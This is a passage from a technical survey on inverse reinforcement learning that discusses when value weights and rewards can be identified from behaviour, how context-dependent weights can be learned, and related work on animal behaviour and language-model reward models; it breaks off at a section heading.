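Cao and colleagues treat the case where behaviour continues indefinitely, the agent discounts the future and outcomes may be random. Suppose the learner knows the agent's policy π completely, along with β, the discount factor and the probabilities P of moving between states. Their first theorem shows that the learner can pick any function v from states to numbers and find exactly one reward under which π is the best maximum entropy policy and v(s) is the agent's expected total from state s onwards, including the bonus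 that the maximum entropy model gives for varied behaviour:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Counting also shows that many rewards can fit the same policy. With 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, three per state, because the four probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward. An agent may take an action because it is rewarding in itself or because of where it leads, and the policy reflects only the combined effect.

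A second agent can help to separate them if it has the same reward but discounts the future differently, or if its actions have different consequences. The two situations must differ enough. Cao and colleagues call them value-distinguishing if the equation

u₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s, a) u₁(s′) = u₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s, a) u₂(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions u₁ and u₂ is constant. Their second theorem shows that, in this case, either no single reward explains both agents or the reward is identifiable up to an added constant.

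Observing one agent can be enough to identify its reward if the agent has a deadline. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues to agents that act for a fixed number of steps, with a reward that stays the same throughout and a known reward at the end. An agent near its deadline has few later rewards to consider, so its behaviour there helps the learner separate immediate rewards from later ones. For instance, if the outcome of each action is certain, the agent can stay in its starting state, and it can reach every state within d moves, then any deadline of at least d + 1 steps makes the reward identifiable up to a constant.

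Restricting the reward also helps. The learner may know that the reward depends only on the state, as it would if a driver cared about each stretch of road but not about the turns. Two stretches are linked if a driver could turn into either from the same place, or if a chain of such links connects them. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked.

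Rawat and Rust report another condition, which van der Laan and colleagues published in 2026. The reward is exactly identifiable if the learner knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Doing nothing might be such a policy, if the learner can safely assume that its reward is always zero. The condition provides one equation per state, which matches the number of unknowns left by Cao and colleagues' theorem.

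### Several experts and known features

The condition about value-distinguishing situations is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test that a computer can run. Two experts who share a reward give the learner one equation for each state and action. With n states, there are 2n unknowns, which are each expert's expected total from each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated examples with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the rank needed for identifiability.

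In real environments, part of the state often changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward in this case. For example, a driver may hate rain, but choosing a different route doesn't affect whether it rains, so adding a penalty to the reward of every rainy state would not change the driver's choices.

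Known features can remove this obstacle. Rolland and colleagues extend their test to rewards that are weighted sums of d given features, the form that value weights take. If no weighted sum of the features gives a constant reward, the learner can recover the weights if and only if a larger matrix that includes the features has rank 2n + d. If some weighted sum does give a constant, the required rank is 2n + d − 1, and the learner can recover the reward only up to a constant.

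Rolland and colleagues tried this on a standard economic model of a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. The model had 400 states, and the learner observed firms in two environments, one with more volatile productivity than the other. For an unrestricted reward, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed, so the data did not determine the reward. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment. The rank was now 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and the learner recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 from the same data.

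These theorems assume that β is known and the noise model is correct. If people err in some other way, a learner may settle on a single set of weights that is wrong.

### Units and equivalent groundings

Even identifiable weights depend on the units of the scores, as the earlier example with fuel showed. If the learner halves the unit of time, the efficiency scores double, and a driver's weights change from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2) while her β falls from 10 to about 6.7. The probability of each route stays the same, so the learner cannot tell from her choices which units are right.

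The rate at which she trades one thing for another also stays the same. On either description, she would accept one extra unit of time, in the original units, to save two units of fuel.

A learned grounding therefore has to get the relative scales of the values right. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call two groundings equivalent if they rank all trajectories the same way under every weighted sum. Agreeing on each value separately is not enough. Suppose experts tell the learner only that the city is more efficient and the highway more sustainable. The learner could match both judgments and still score the highway's efficiency at −2.8 instead of −2.1. With weights of (2/3, 1/3), the highway's total would then drop to −2.27, below the city's −1.87, and the learner would predict the wrong route.

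Their Proposition 2 gives a sufficient condition for equivalence. For every trajectory, the true scores must equal the learned scores multiplied by some positive number b, plus a constant for each value:

G(trajectory) = b Ĝ(trajectory) + K

Here Ĝ is the learned grounding and K lists the constants, which may differ between values. The factor b must be the same for all values, or the learned grounding would change the rate at which an agent trades one value for another.

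Their Proposition 1, the earlier result about exact graded comparisons, provides this common factor. Such comparisons determine each value up to an added constant, so b is 1 for all of them. Comparisons that record only which trajectory is better don't determine the distances between scores, and if the learner distorts those distances unevenly, generally no choice of weights can correct them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also show that a few comparisons might be enough. If a value's score is a weighted sum of p known features, exact comparisons among p + 1 trajectories determine the score function completely, provided the trajectories' feature totals vary enough to satisfy a rank condition. With three features, four trajectories would be enough. The researchers note that one rarely knows in advance which trajectories to pick or whether the score is linear. Their road simulation used 7,000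 comparisons drawn from 2,500 trajectories.

### The right routes with the wrong weights

That simulation, called Roadworld, uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 stretches of road. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represented its three values, measuring sustainability by fuel consumption, comfort by a discomfort cost that is higher on faster roads, and efficiency by travel time. They computed each cost from the length and type of the road, then divided it by the highest path cost so that the three scores would have similar scales. The learner recovered the grounding almost perfectly. It ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories correctly every time for all ten weightings tested, so errors in the grounding cannot explain the results that follow.

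The researchers simulated ten drivers who always took a best route for their weights. The learner then searched for weights that would reproduce each driver's behaviour. In all ten repetitions, its predicted route from any starting point to the destination matched the driver's, except where routes tied. The learned weights, however, did not always match the driver's. The table shows five of the drivers, with the weights and scores in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

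| True weights | Learned weights | Average scores of the driver's routes | Comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | (−6.80, −8.99, −4.82) | 95.0% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | (−6.80, −8.99, −4.82) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | (−6.77, −9.06, −4.81) | 97.8% |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | (−6.66, −9.47, −4.72) | 99.2% |
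| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | (−6.51, −10.12, −4.77) | 99.0% |

The driver in the top row gives sustainability no weight, but the learner assigned it 0.148 and lowered the efficiency weight from 0.67 to 0.447. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute such errors to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. Roads that save time often save fuel, so a learner can move weight from one value to the other and still predict the same routes.

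The drivers' own scores support this. The top three rows all have a comfort weight of about a third, but very different splits of the remainder between sustainability and efficiency. Yet the first two drivers' average scores match to two decimal places, and the third driver's are close. The comfort weight affects the choice of route far more than the split between the other two weights does.

Correlation is probably only part of the explanation. Fuel and time in Roadworld do not always rise and fall together. For the same length of road, an unclassified road has a fuel penalty of 20 and a time penalty of 25 before rescaling, whereas a tertiary road has penalties of 7 and 50. If the drivers had chosen with maximum entropy noise, enough trips could in principle have used such differences to separate the two weights. But these drivers never erred, so their choices gave the learner only inequalities.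 Because the two values usually favour the same routes, a wide range of weights satisfied those inequalities.

The learner stops updating as soon as its predictions match the driver's routes, so where it stops within that range depends on its arbitrary starting weights. The published weights are averages over ten runs, which may be why several drivers with a true weight of zero received a clearly positive one. Averaging may also have contributed to the near-perfect result for the driver with equal weights, since her true weights lie in the middle.

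The comparisons in the last column also include routes that the drivers did not take, some of them poor. The learned and true weights can rank the poor routes differently, so accuracy falls to 95% for the driver whose learned weights were furthest from the true ones. A researcher with real data could not make this check, because the true weights would be unknown.

Whether such errors matter depends on how the weights are used. Any weights in the range will predict these drivers' choices on these roads, but they may not if circumstances change. If new engines made the fastest roads the worst for fuel, for example, the learned weights would imply that the driver in the top row might give up a little speed to save fuel, which she would never do. Even if nothing changed, it would be a mistake to read 0.148 as a measure of her concern for sustainability.

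Rolland and colleagues show that predictions carry over to a new environment despite an ambiguous reward if and only if observing another expert in that environment would not narrow the reward any further. They demonstrated this on a grid of 100 squares where wind from one of several directions pushes the agent. Because the agent cannot influence the wind, its reward is never identifiable. But after the learner had observed four experts under different wind patterns, further experts did not narrow the reward, and the rewards that fitted the observed behaviour also led to optimal policies under new wind patterns.

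Value weights can be checked in a similar way. If a driver always takes a best route, each route she passes over gives a linear inequality, W·(G(taken) − G(passed over)) ≥ 0. The weights that fit her choices are those that satisfy every inequality. Linear programming can find the lowest and highest fitting weight for each value, and can test whether all the fitting weights favour the same route on a new map. For the driver in the top row of the table, the range for sustainability would include 0 and any weight at which a run stopped after matching her routes.

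## How can the weights be made to depend on context?

Letting the weights vary with context requires choosing what kind of function W(c) to allow. A very flexible function can fit any pattern in the choices, including accidental ones, while a simpler function gives predictions for unseen contexts, though these may be wrong. The options also depend on whether the learner can observe the context, such as the recorded purpose of a trip, or has to infer it from behaviour.

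### Tables, functions and rules

The simplest approach is to list the contexts and give each its own weights, so that W(c) = W_c. The learner sorts the trips by context and runs the maximum entropy updates on each group separately. For the driver with an efficiency weight of 0.8 on business trips and 0.5 on holiday, the result is a table with two rows. A table includes no assumptions about how contexts resemble each other, so it gives no prediction for a context without data. It also grows quickly, since two trip purposes, two kinds of weather and 24 hours of the day make 96 contexts.

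A learner can instead compute the weights from features of the context. Let ψ(c) be a list of such features, for example whether the trip is for business and whether it is raining. A common choice of function is the softmax of a linear map:

W_i(c) = exp(a_i·ψ(c)) / Σ_k exp(a_k·ψ(c))

Here a_i is a list of coefficients for value i, and the sum runs over all the values. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. It also means that each feature multiplies the ratio between two weights by a fixed factor. Suppose the driver's ratio of efficiency to sustainability is 1 on a dry holiday and 4 on a dry business trip. If rain lowers the holiday ratio to 2/3, the model predicts a ratio of 4 × 2/3 for a wet business trip, which is an efficiency weight of 0.73. The learner can make this prediction without having seen a wet business trip, but the prediction is wrong if rain makes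 no difference to the driver on business. A neural network in place of the linear map could learn that exception, given enough data.

Fitting the function takes one more step than fitting fixed weights. For trips in context c, the gradient for the weights is still g = β × (agent's average scores − model's average scores). Writing z_i for a_i·ψ(c), the chain rule gives the gradient for z_i as

W_i × (g_i − Σ_k W_k g_k)

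The learner raises z_i if the gradient for value i is above the weighted average for all the values. Multiplying the gradient for z_i by ψ(c) gives the gradient for the coefficients, which all contexts share. The reward is no longer linear in the parameters, so small steps are not guaranteed to lead to the best overall fit.

Rules and decision trees divide the contexts into a few regions and use one set of weights in each, so W(c) = W_r for every context c in region r. For example, a rule list might assign the driver (0.8, 0.2) on business, (0.4, 0.6) on a wet holiday and (0.5, 0.5) otherwise. To grow a tree, the learner tries different ways of splitting the contexts in two, fits weights on each side, and keeps the split that makes the observed choices most probable. It then splits each region in the same way until further splits barely improve the fit. People can read the result easily,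 but the weights change abruptly at the boundaries between regions.

### A shared grounding with contextual weights

In the symposium abstract that defined contextual value weights, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also propose a two-module architecture for learning them. All agents share the first module, which computes the value scores from features of an option, such as a route's length and average speed. Each agent has its own version of the second, which computes the weights from features of the context.

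The two modules learn from different data. The domain experts' comparisons on each value form a dataset D_V, which does not include context. Each agent j supplies a dataset D_j of overall comparisons, each with the context in which the agent made it. Both kinds of comparison can be graded, or can record only that one option is better or that the two are equal. The abstract does not specify a loss function, but it refers to work that fits the Bradley-Terry model.

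Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write the learning task as a two-level problem:

minimise Σ_j L_W(D_j, G*) over the weight models W_j

subject to G* minimising L_G(D_V)

L_G measures how badly a grounding fits the experts' comparisons, and L_W measures how badly the weights and grounding together fit an agent's comparisons. The two-level problem fits the grounding first so that the learner can't explain an agent's choices by contradicting the experts. If a driver keeps taking the city route, for instance, a learner that fitted everything at once could raise the efficiency weight, or it could wrongly score the city route as more sustainable than the experts judged it to be.

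Two-level problems are awkward to solve by gradient descent, so the abstract suggests minimising a single loss, Σ_j L_W + λL_G, where λ sets how much the experts' comparisons count. This is only a soft constraint, so if λ is too small, the learner can distort the grounding a little to fit the agents better. The risk grows with the number of agents, because each one adds a term to the sum while the experts' term stays the same size. The abstract mentions adjusting λ during training. A simpler remedy is to fit the grounding, freeze it and then fit the weights, as the same group did for fixed weights.

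Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues worry that a flexible weight model might assign a person different weights at 9:00 and at 9:01. They think a person should not have infinitely many value systems, even if there are infinitely many contexts, so they suggest using clustering, rules or heuristic search to limit the number of contexts that trigger a change.

A tree would keep the number of value systems small, but it would not prevent sudden changes. If it splits the day at 9:00, the weights change between 8:59 and 9:00, possibly by a lot. A softmax of a linear map allows many value systems but changes the weights gradually. For example, if a driver's efficiency weight falls smoothly from 0.8 at 9:00 to 0.5 at 17:00, the driver has a different value system every minute, but the weight changes by less than 0.001 from one minute to the next. Sudden changes are more worrying in a flexible network trained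 on too little data, which could produce large jumps at arbitrary times.

According to the abstract, which reports no experiment, a planned test on real route choices would require extending the context model to sequences of decisions.

### Contextual weights as fixed weights on more features

A table of contextual weights is equivalent to one fixed set of weights on a longer list of features. To make the list, multiply each value's score by an indicator that is 1 in one context and 0 in all others. With two values and two contexts, there are four features:

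| Option | Efficiency × business | Sustainability × business | Efficiency × holiday | Sustainability × holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, business trip | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway, business trip | −2.1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| City, holiday | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Highway, holiday | 0 | 0 | −2.1 | −1.2 |

The fixed weights (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5) give totals of −1.84, −1.92, −1.90 and −1.65, the same as the contextual weights gave. In general,

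W(c)·G(e) = Σ_k Σ_i W_i(k) × [1 if c = k, otherwise 0] × G_i(e)

where k runs over the contexts and i over the values. The methods for fixed weights therefore apply to contextual weights too. The one difference is that the weights have to sum to one within each context. If a learner required only that all four weights have a fixed total, it could give the business columns more of that total than the holiday columns. In the maximum entropy model, this would mean that the driver chooses more consistently on business.

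The equivalence also means that whether the weights or the values change is partly a matter of description. A driver whose weight on efficiency changes between business and holiday trips would make the same choices as one with constant weights on two values, "efficiency on business" and "efficiency on holiday". In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) keep the weights fixed and let the context change the features, so that a robot's distance from a stove stops mattering when the stove is cold.

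Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, use a more general version of the equivalence. A contextual Markov decision process has a context that stays the same throughout an episode and can affect both the rewards and the consequences of actions. In the linear version of their model, the context is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the reward weights are

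W(c) = c_1 W_1 + c_2 W_2 + …

A context can therefore be a mix. If a trip counts as 70% business and 30% holiday, the driver's efficiency weight is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Each enlarged feature is now a context number multiplied by a score, and the reward is linear in the parameters, as it was with fixed weights.

To fit the parameters, Belogolovsky and colleagues assume that the agent behaves optimally in every context. For each context, the learner finds the best policy under its current weights and calculates how much better that policy scores than the agent's behaviour. The loss is this difference averaged across contexts. It is never negative, is zero when the learner's weights make the agent's behaviour optimal in every context, and is convex in the linear version. The update direction is the difference between the agent's average scores and the learner's, multiplied by the context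 numbers. A single trajectory per context gives an unbiased estimate if it is long enough.

One could also add the context to the state and run an ordinary IRL algorithm on the enlarged problem, but this is slow. With 96 contexts, the 714 stretches of road in the Shanghai network would become 68,544 states. Belogolovsky and colleagues tested this approach on a grid of 12 squares against their own algorithm, which handles one context at a time. Their algorithm's running time per update stayed constant as the number of contexts grew, while the time for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on the enlarged problem increased.

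They also tested the method on a simulated highway, where the context determines how much the driver cares about speed, collisions and staying on the road. An ambulance, for example, puts speed first and may leave the road, whereas a bus avoids both collisions and driving off-road. The learned mapping produced good driving in contexts that were not in the training data. (In this example, the context describes who is driving. An agent's identity can serve as a context feature like any other.)

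Another simulation was built from hospital records of patients with sepsis. The context consisted of facts that stay constant during treatment, such as age, and the state consisted of changing measurements, such as blood pressure. The learner's policies achieved nearly the same total reward as the simulated expert, though they often chose different actions. The learner also needed far less training data to do well in new contexts than behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward. Belogolovsky and colleagues measured total reward and how often the actions matched the expert's, but neither measure shows that the learned weights were close to the true ones.

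Letting the context affect the consequences of actions also helps when learning value weights. A doctor may treat an older patient differently because the drugs act differently, even though the doctor's priorities are the same. A driver may avoid the city at rush hour only because traffic is slower then. A learner that used average travel times for the whole day would wrongly attribute the driver's choice to a change in the weights.

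### Contexts the learner cannot observe

Often nobody has recorded the context. The learner may have a driver's routes but not know which trips were for business. It can then assume that there are K hidden contexts, each with its own weights, and that each trip belongs to one of them:

P(route) = Σ_k p_k P(route | W_k)

Here p_k is the share of trips in context k. Such a mixture is usually fitted with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each trip belongs to each context, given the current weights. The second updates each context's weights, counting every trip in proportion to its probability of belonging to that context.

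Suppose half of a driver's trips are for business, β is 10, and the current efficiency weights are 0.8 for business and 0.5 for holiday. The model predicts the city route on 69% of business trips and 8% of holiday trips. If the driver takes the city route, the probability that the trip is for business is 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.08), or about 90%, compared with about 25% if the driver takes the highway. So a city trip counts more than three times as much as a highway trip when the learner updates the business weights.

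This method groups trips, whereas the algorithm for societies described earlier groups agents. The groups get only generic labels, such as "context 1", so a researcher has to work out whether each one corresponds to business trips, bad weather or something else.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the list of hidden contexts with a variable m, which may be continuous. One neural network infers m from a trajectory, and another computes the reward f(s, a, m). Both learn from a mixed set of unlabelled demonstrations. If training only rewarded matching the demonstrations, the reward network could ignore m and learn an average reward for all the tasks. The objective therefore includes a term that favours rewards under which different values of m lead to recognisably different behaviour.

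After training, a single demonstration of a new task is enough to infer m. In one simulation, a point had to reach a goal on the far side of a barrier. Yu and colleagues gave one demonstration with a new goal, then moved the barrier from the left to the right. Policies that imitated the demonstrations scored about −29, because they kept heading for where the gap had been. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, compared with −5.4 for an expert.

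Their reward function is a neural network and m has no named components, so m is not a set of value weights. Restricting the reward to m·R(s, a), where R is a known grounding, would make it one. Even then, the method would need at least one trajectory from each new context before it could predict anything there. A function of observed features, such as the mapping that Belogolovsky and colleagues learn, can make predictions in a new context without any trajectories from it.

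### Contexts that change along the way

The purpose of a trip normally stays the same from start to finish. Other contexts change during the trip, as for the drivers imagined by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues who switch to sustainability in a densely populated area. For a context that stays fixed, the total for a route is W(c)·G(route). For one that changes, the learner has to apply the weights to each stretch before adding up:

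W(c_1)·R(stretch 1) + W(c_2)·R(stretch 2) + …

If the context depends only on where the driver is, this is still an ordinary reward function of states and actions, and the maximum entropy algorithm works as before. The enlarged feature set gives each route separate scores for fuel burned inside and outside the district.

However, a driver who can choose whether to enter the district can also choose which weights apply, which leads to odd predictions. Suppose the driver's weights on efficiency and sustainability are (0.8, 0.2) outside the district and (0.5, 0.5) inside it. Two routes, one entirely inside the district and one entirely outside, take the same time and burn the same fuel, so both score −1.0 on efficiency and −0.4 on sustainability. The outside route totals −0.88 and the inside route −0.70. With β = 10, the model predicts that the driver will take the inside route 86% of the time.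 The change in weights was supposed to express concern about burning fuel near people's homes, but it makes the model predict that the driver will favor the route through the district.

One way to avoid this is to assume that agents plan with their present weights, as if these would never change. Several models of animal behaviour do so. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward at time t as

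r_t(s) = Σ_k α_k,t u_k(s)

where u_k is a "goal map" that assigns a reward to each place, and α_k,t is the weight on that map at time t. To find the animal's policy at time t, they solve the decision problem as though r_t would last.

Both the maps and the weights are unknown, so the learner alternates between updating the maps and updating the weights. It models each weight as a random walk with small steps, since hunger and fatigue change slowly compared with individual decisions. For thirsty mice in a maze with 127 junctions and endpoints, it found one map centred on the water and another centred on the way home.

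Unlike value weights, these weights can be negative and need not sum to one, and their overall size takes the place of β. The maps correspond to the grounding, but the learner infers them from the same behaviour as the weights, and the researchers name them afterwards. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a related model with a reward of the form φ(s, a)·w(t), which is W·R with time as the context.

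Other researchers think that animals switch between distinct goals rather than drifting gradually. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the animal has one of several hidden intentions at any moment, each with its own reward function. The intentions follow a Markov chain, so the probability of switching depends only on the current intention. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), Ke, Wu and colleagues let this probability depend on the animal's location as well. For example, a mouse that is still near the water has probably just drunk and is likely to switch to another goal, whereas one far from the water may be getting thirsty again. Ke and colleagues also let the reward depend on the last few places the animal visited.

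Keeping track of past places greatly increases the number of states. Remembering two places in the maze already requires 127², or 16,129, states. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a recurrent neural network to condense the history into a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step, the network outputs a probability for each intention. The learner multiplies this by the probability of the observed action under that intention, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is the same calculation as for the driver's business trips, except that the network's intention probabilities change from step to step. The learner then updates each intention's reward separately.

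With three intentions, the model recovered water-seeking, returning home and exploring in the mouse data. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model (closer to zero is better). This comparison may overstate the new model's advantage, because in the maze experiment the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step. The input may therefore contain the move the network is helping to predict.

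A context can also determine an order of priority instead of weights. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to infer which context applies to each state from a few expert demonstrations. The method takes everything else about the problem as given, including the order of priority in each context.

### Prompts as contexts

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They train models partly with reward models, which score responses by how much people would like them. What makes a response good depends on the prompt; creativity, for example, matters more in a story than in a tax calculation. If the prompt is the context c and the response is the option e, a reward model can have the form W(c)·G(c, e). The weights W depend on the prompt, and the scores G usually do too, because whether an answer is helpful depends on the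 question.

Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They first trained a model to predict ratings of responses on named objectives such as honesty, verbosity and safety. They then trained a small "gating" network to weight these objectives according to the context. The architecture and order of training are close to those in the symposium abstract, but ArmoRM has a single weight function for everyone instead of one for each agent.

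Ratings on many objectives are expensive. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, start from ordinary comparisons, which record only which of two responses someone preferred. They assume that each comparison comes from one of K hidden groups with different reward functions r_k:

P(A preferred to B | prompt) = Σ_k f_k(prompt) × σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so each term contains a Bradley-Terry probability, and f_k is the weight on group k, which a network computes from the prompt. The formula averages probabilities, whereas a value system averages scores. Suppose two reward functions have equal weight, and response A is better by 10 on one and worse by 1 on the other. A weighted sum gives A an advantage of 4.5 and predicts that people will prefer it 99% of the time. The mixture predicts 63%, because A's large advantage with one group does not affect how often the other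 group chooses B. The f_k therefore describe how common each kind of judgement is for a given prompt, not how one person trades off values.

In a second stage, Shen and colleagues add information about what the user wants and adjust the weights with about 50 labelled examples per attribute. For each example, they multiply each reward function's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where the loss measures how badly that function predicted the preference and τ sets the size of the adjustment. They then rescale the weights to sum to one and train the network to reproduce them.

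On a test set covering nine attributes, such as clarity and humour, a single reward function predicted 66% of preferences correctly. A mixture with fixed weights reached 78%, and one with contextual weights reached 82%. Most of the improvement came from using several reward functions, and the rest from adapting their weights to the context. ArmoRM, a larger model trained on more than 500,000 detailed labels, reached 84%, but did worse than Shen and colleagues' model on a second test set. The contexts in these tests included an explicit statement of which criterion the user cared about. Inferring priorities from less direct clues, such as a user's earlier messages, would be harder, and Shen and colleagues leave it to future work.

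In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) return to weighted sums of scores. They train a network to compute the weights from the prompt, but obtain the target weights in a questionable way. They use every reward model to score the response that people preferred, then apply a softmax to the scores. They reason that a preferred response has a good balance of qualities, so its high scores indicate what matters for that prompt.

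This ignores the response that people rejected. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 on accuracy and 3 on creativity, and the rejected one scores 0 and 4. People gave up some creativity for accuracy, and a weighted sum ranks their choice higher only if the weight on creativity is below 2/3. With a softmax temperature of 1, however, the method sets that weight to 0.73, which ranks the rejected response higher. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting weights help to train a better language model, but the weights are not estimates of the trade-offs people made.

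Other work on language models leaves the choice of weights to the user. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) concerns a single model that takes any set of weights as input and adapts its responses to them. *MATO* (2026) starts from weights that the user provides and adjusts them as the model writes. Both need someone to state at least a starting set of weights, a step that inverse reinforcement learning tries to make unnecessary.

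## What does dependence on context do to identifiability?

When the weights vary with context, the learner has to estimate more unknowns from the same choices. Most of the consequences follow algebraically from the weighted-sum model with maximum entropy noise, so they are not empirical findings about people. Published theorems mainly cover the harder case, in which nobody recorded the context.

### Each context needs its own trade-offs

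Suppose the learner knows the context of every trip and keeps a table with separate weights for each one. For two options a and b in context c, the equation for the log-odds becomes

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β(c) W(c)·(G(a) − G(b))

Each context has its own unknown weights, so trips made in one context don't help identify the weights in another. The span condition for fixed weights therefore has to hold separately in every context, using only the options available there.

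Consider a driver who weighs efficiency, sustainability and safety. Business trips offer all sorts of trade-offs. On holiday, the driver goes to the mountains, where the faster of two routes always saves fuel as well, by the same number of units. Let d be this common difference between two holiday routes and s their difference in safety. The log-odds are

β[(w₁ + w₂)d + w₃s]

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on efficiency, sustainability and safety. Holiday trips can determine the safety weight and the sum of the other two. But weights of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) predict the same holiday choices, however many trips the learner observes.

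This can make the weights seem to change when they do not. Suppose the driver's weights are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) on every trip, and the learner knows β and starts from equal weights. It will find the right weights for business trips. On holiday trips, every update moves the first two weights by the same amount, so the learner stops at (0.35, 0.35, 0.3). A reader of the table would conclude that the driver cares far more about fuel on holiday. A softmax of a linear map could use data from other contexts to separate the first two holiday weights, but the estimate would then depend on the assumed form of the function.

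Variation in context can also help if it changes the options but not the weights. Suppose the city and the highway offer their usual trade-off by day, but lighter congestion at night gives them the same trade-off as the tunnel and the bypass in the earlier example. If the weights and β are the same day and night, a driver's shares of city trips, 34% by day and 88% at night, again determine that β is 10 and the efficiency weight is 2/3. If the weights and β may differ between day and night, the same data show only that the efficiency weight is below 8/11 by day and above 4/9 at night.

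A third set of conditions would test whether the weights are fixed. Suppose during roadworks the city route is better by 0.2 on efficiency and worse by 0.3 on sustainability. The fixed weights predict the driver will take it 58% of the time. If the true share is far from 58%, something changed with the circumstances, though not necessarily the weights.

### Did the weights change, or the scores?

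Suppose one driver weighs efficiency and sustainability equally on every trip, but counts a lost minute as twice as inefficient on business trips. A second driver scores time the same way on every trip, but gives efficiency a weight of 1/2 on holiday and 2/3 on business. The two drivers are identical on holiday. On business, their totals are as follows.

| Business trip | Equal weights, efficiency score doubled | Weights of 2/3 and 1/3, scores unchanged |
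|---|---|---|
| City | −2.80 | −1.87 |
| Highway | −2.70 | −1.80 |

For any route, the total on the right is two thirds of the total on the left, so both drivers have the same preferences on every trip. If they never err, we cannot use any record of their choices to distinguish a change in weights from a change in grounding.

Noise alone does not make the weights identifiable. With β = 10, the driver on the left takes the city on 27% of business trips and the driver on the right on 34%. But the driver on the right would also take it on 27% if β were 15 on business trips. Even if β is known to be 10 throughout, the 34% could come from a driver with equal weights. If that driver multiplied the efficiency score by 4/3 and the sustainability score by 2/3 on business trips, the totals would be exactly those in the right-hand column.

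The same rescaling works for any contextual weights W_i(c). We choose fixed positive weights W_i and multiply each value's score in context c by W_i(c)/W_i. When we then weight the rescaled scores by W_i, the fixed weights cancel and every option keeps its total.

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to hold the grounding fixed, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do in their symposium abstract. If "efficiency" just means minutes, fixing the grounding is a harmless convention, and any change in how much minutes count is a change in the weights. Fixing it is a stronger claim if "efficiency" is supposed to mean what people mean by the word.

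The other way is to collect separate judgements about each value in each context. The domain experts' comparisons in the abstract carry no context, so they could not reveal a grounding that changes with context. Adding a context label would not be enough if the experts only said which of two business routes was more efficient, because doubling the scores leaves their order unchanged. Graded comparisons can detect the doubling if the judge uses the same scale in both contexts, because the degree of preference for the city on efficiency would be 0.57 on holiday and 0.65 on business.

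Comparisons across contexts can detect it even without grades. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use such comparisons, which they call contextual feature queries. A person sees two states of a robot's surroundings and says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as keeping its distance from a laptop, or that there is no difference. The two states can differ in context, such as whether the robot's mug is full. The learner first uses these answers to fit how context changes each feature's score, then learns the trade-offs between features from ordinary preferences.

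The driver could be asked whether the city on a business trip serves efficiency better than the highway on holiday. The answer is yes if the scores are unchanged (−1.8 against −2.1) and no if they are doubled (−3.6 against −2.1). People asked which trip wastes more time are judging the grounding, but if they answer according to how much the waste would bother them, their answers already include the weight, and the learner will attribute a change in priorities to a change in the grounding.

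Some changes in meaning are easier to notice. Suppose housemates stop treating fairness as an equal division of work and start treating it as balanced give and take, but no value on the learner's list tracks who owes whom a favour. If the choices in the new context offer more trade-offs than there are unknowns, no set of weights will fit them all. A learner can mistake a change in grounding entirely for a change in weights only when the new scores are weighted sums of the old ones, apart from constants that are the same for every option.

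### Consistency can change too

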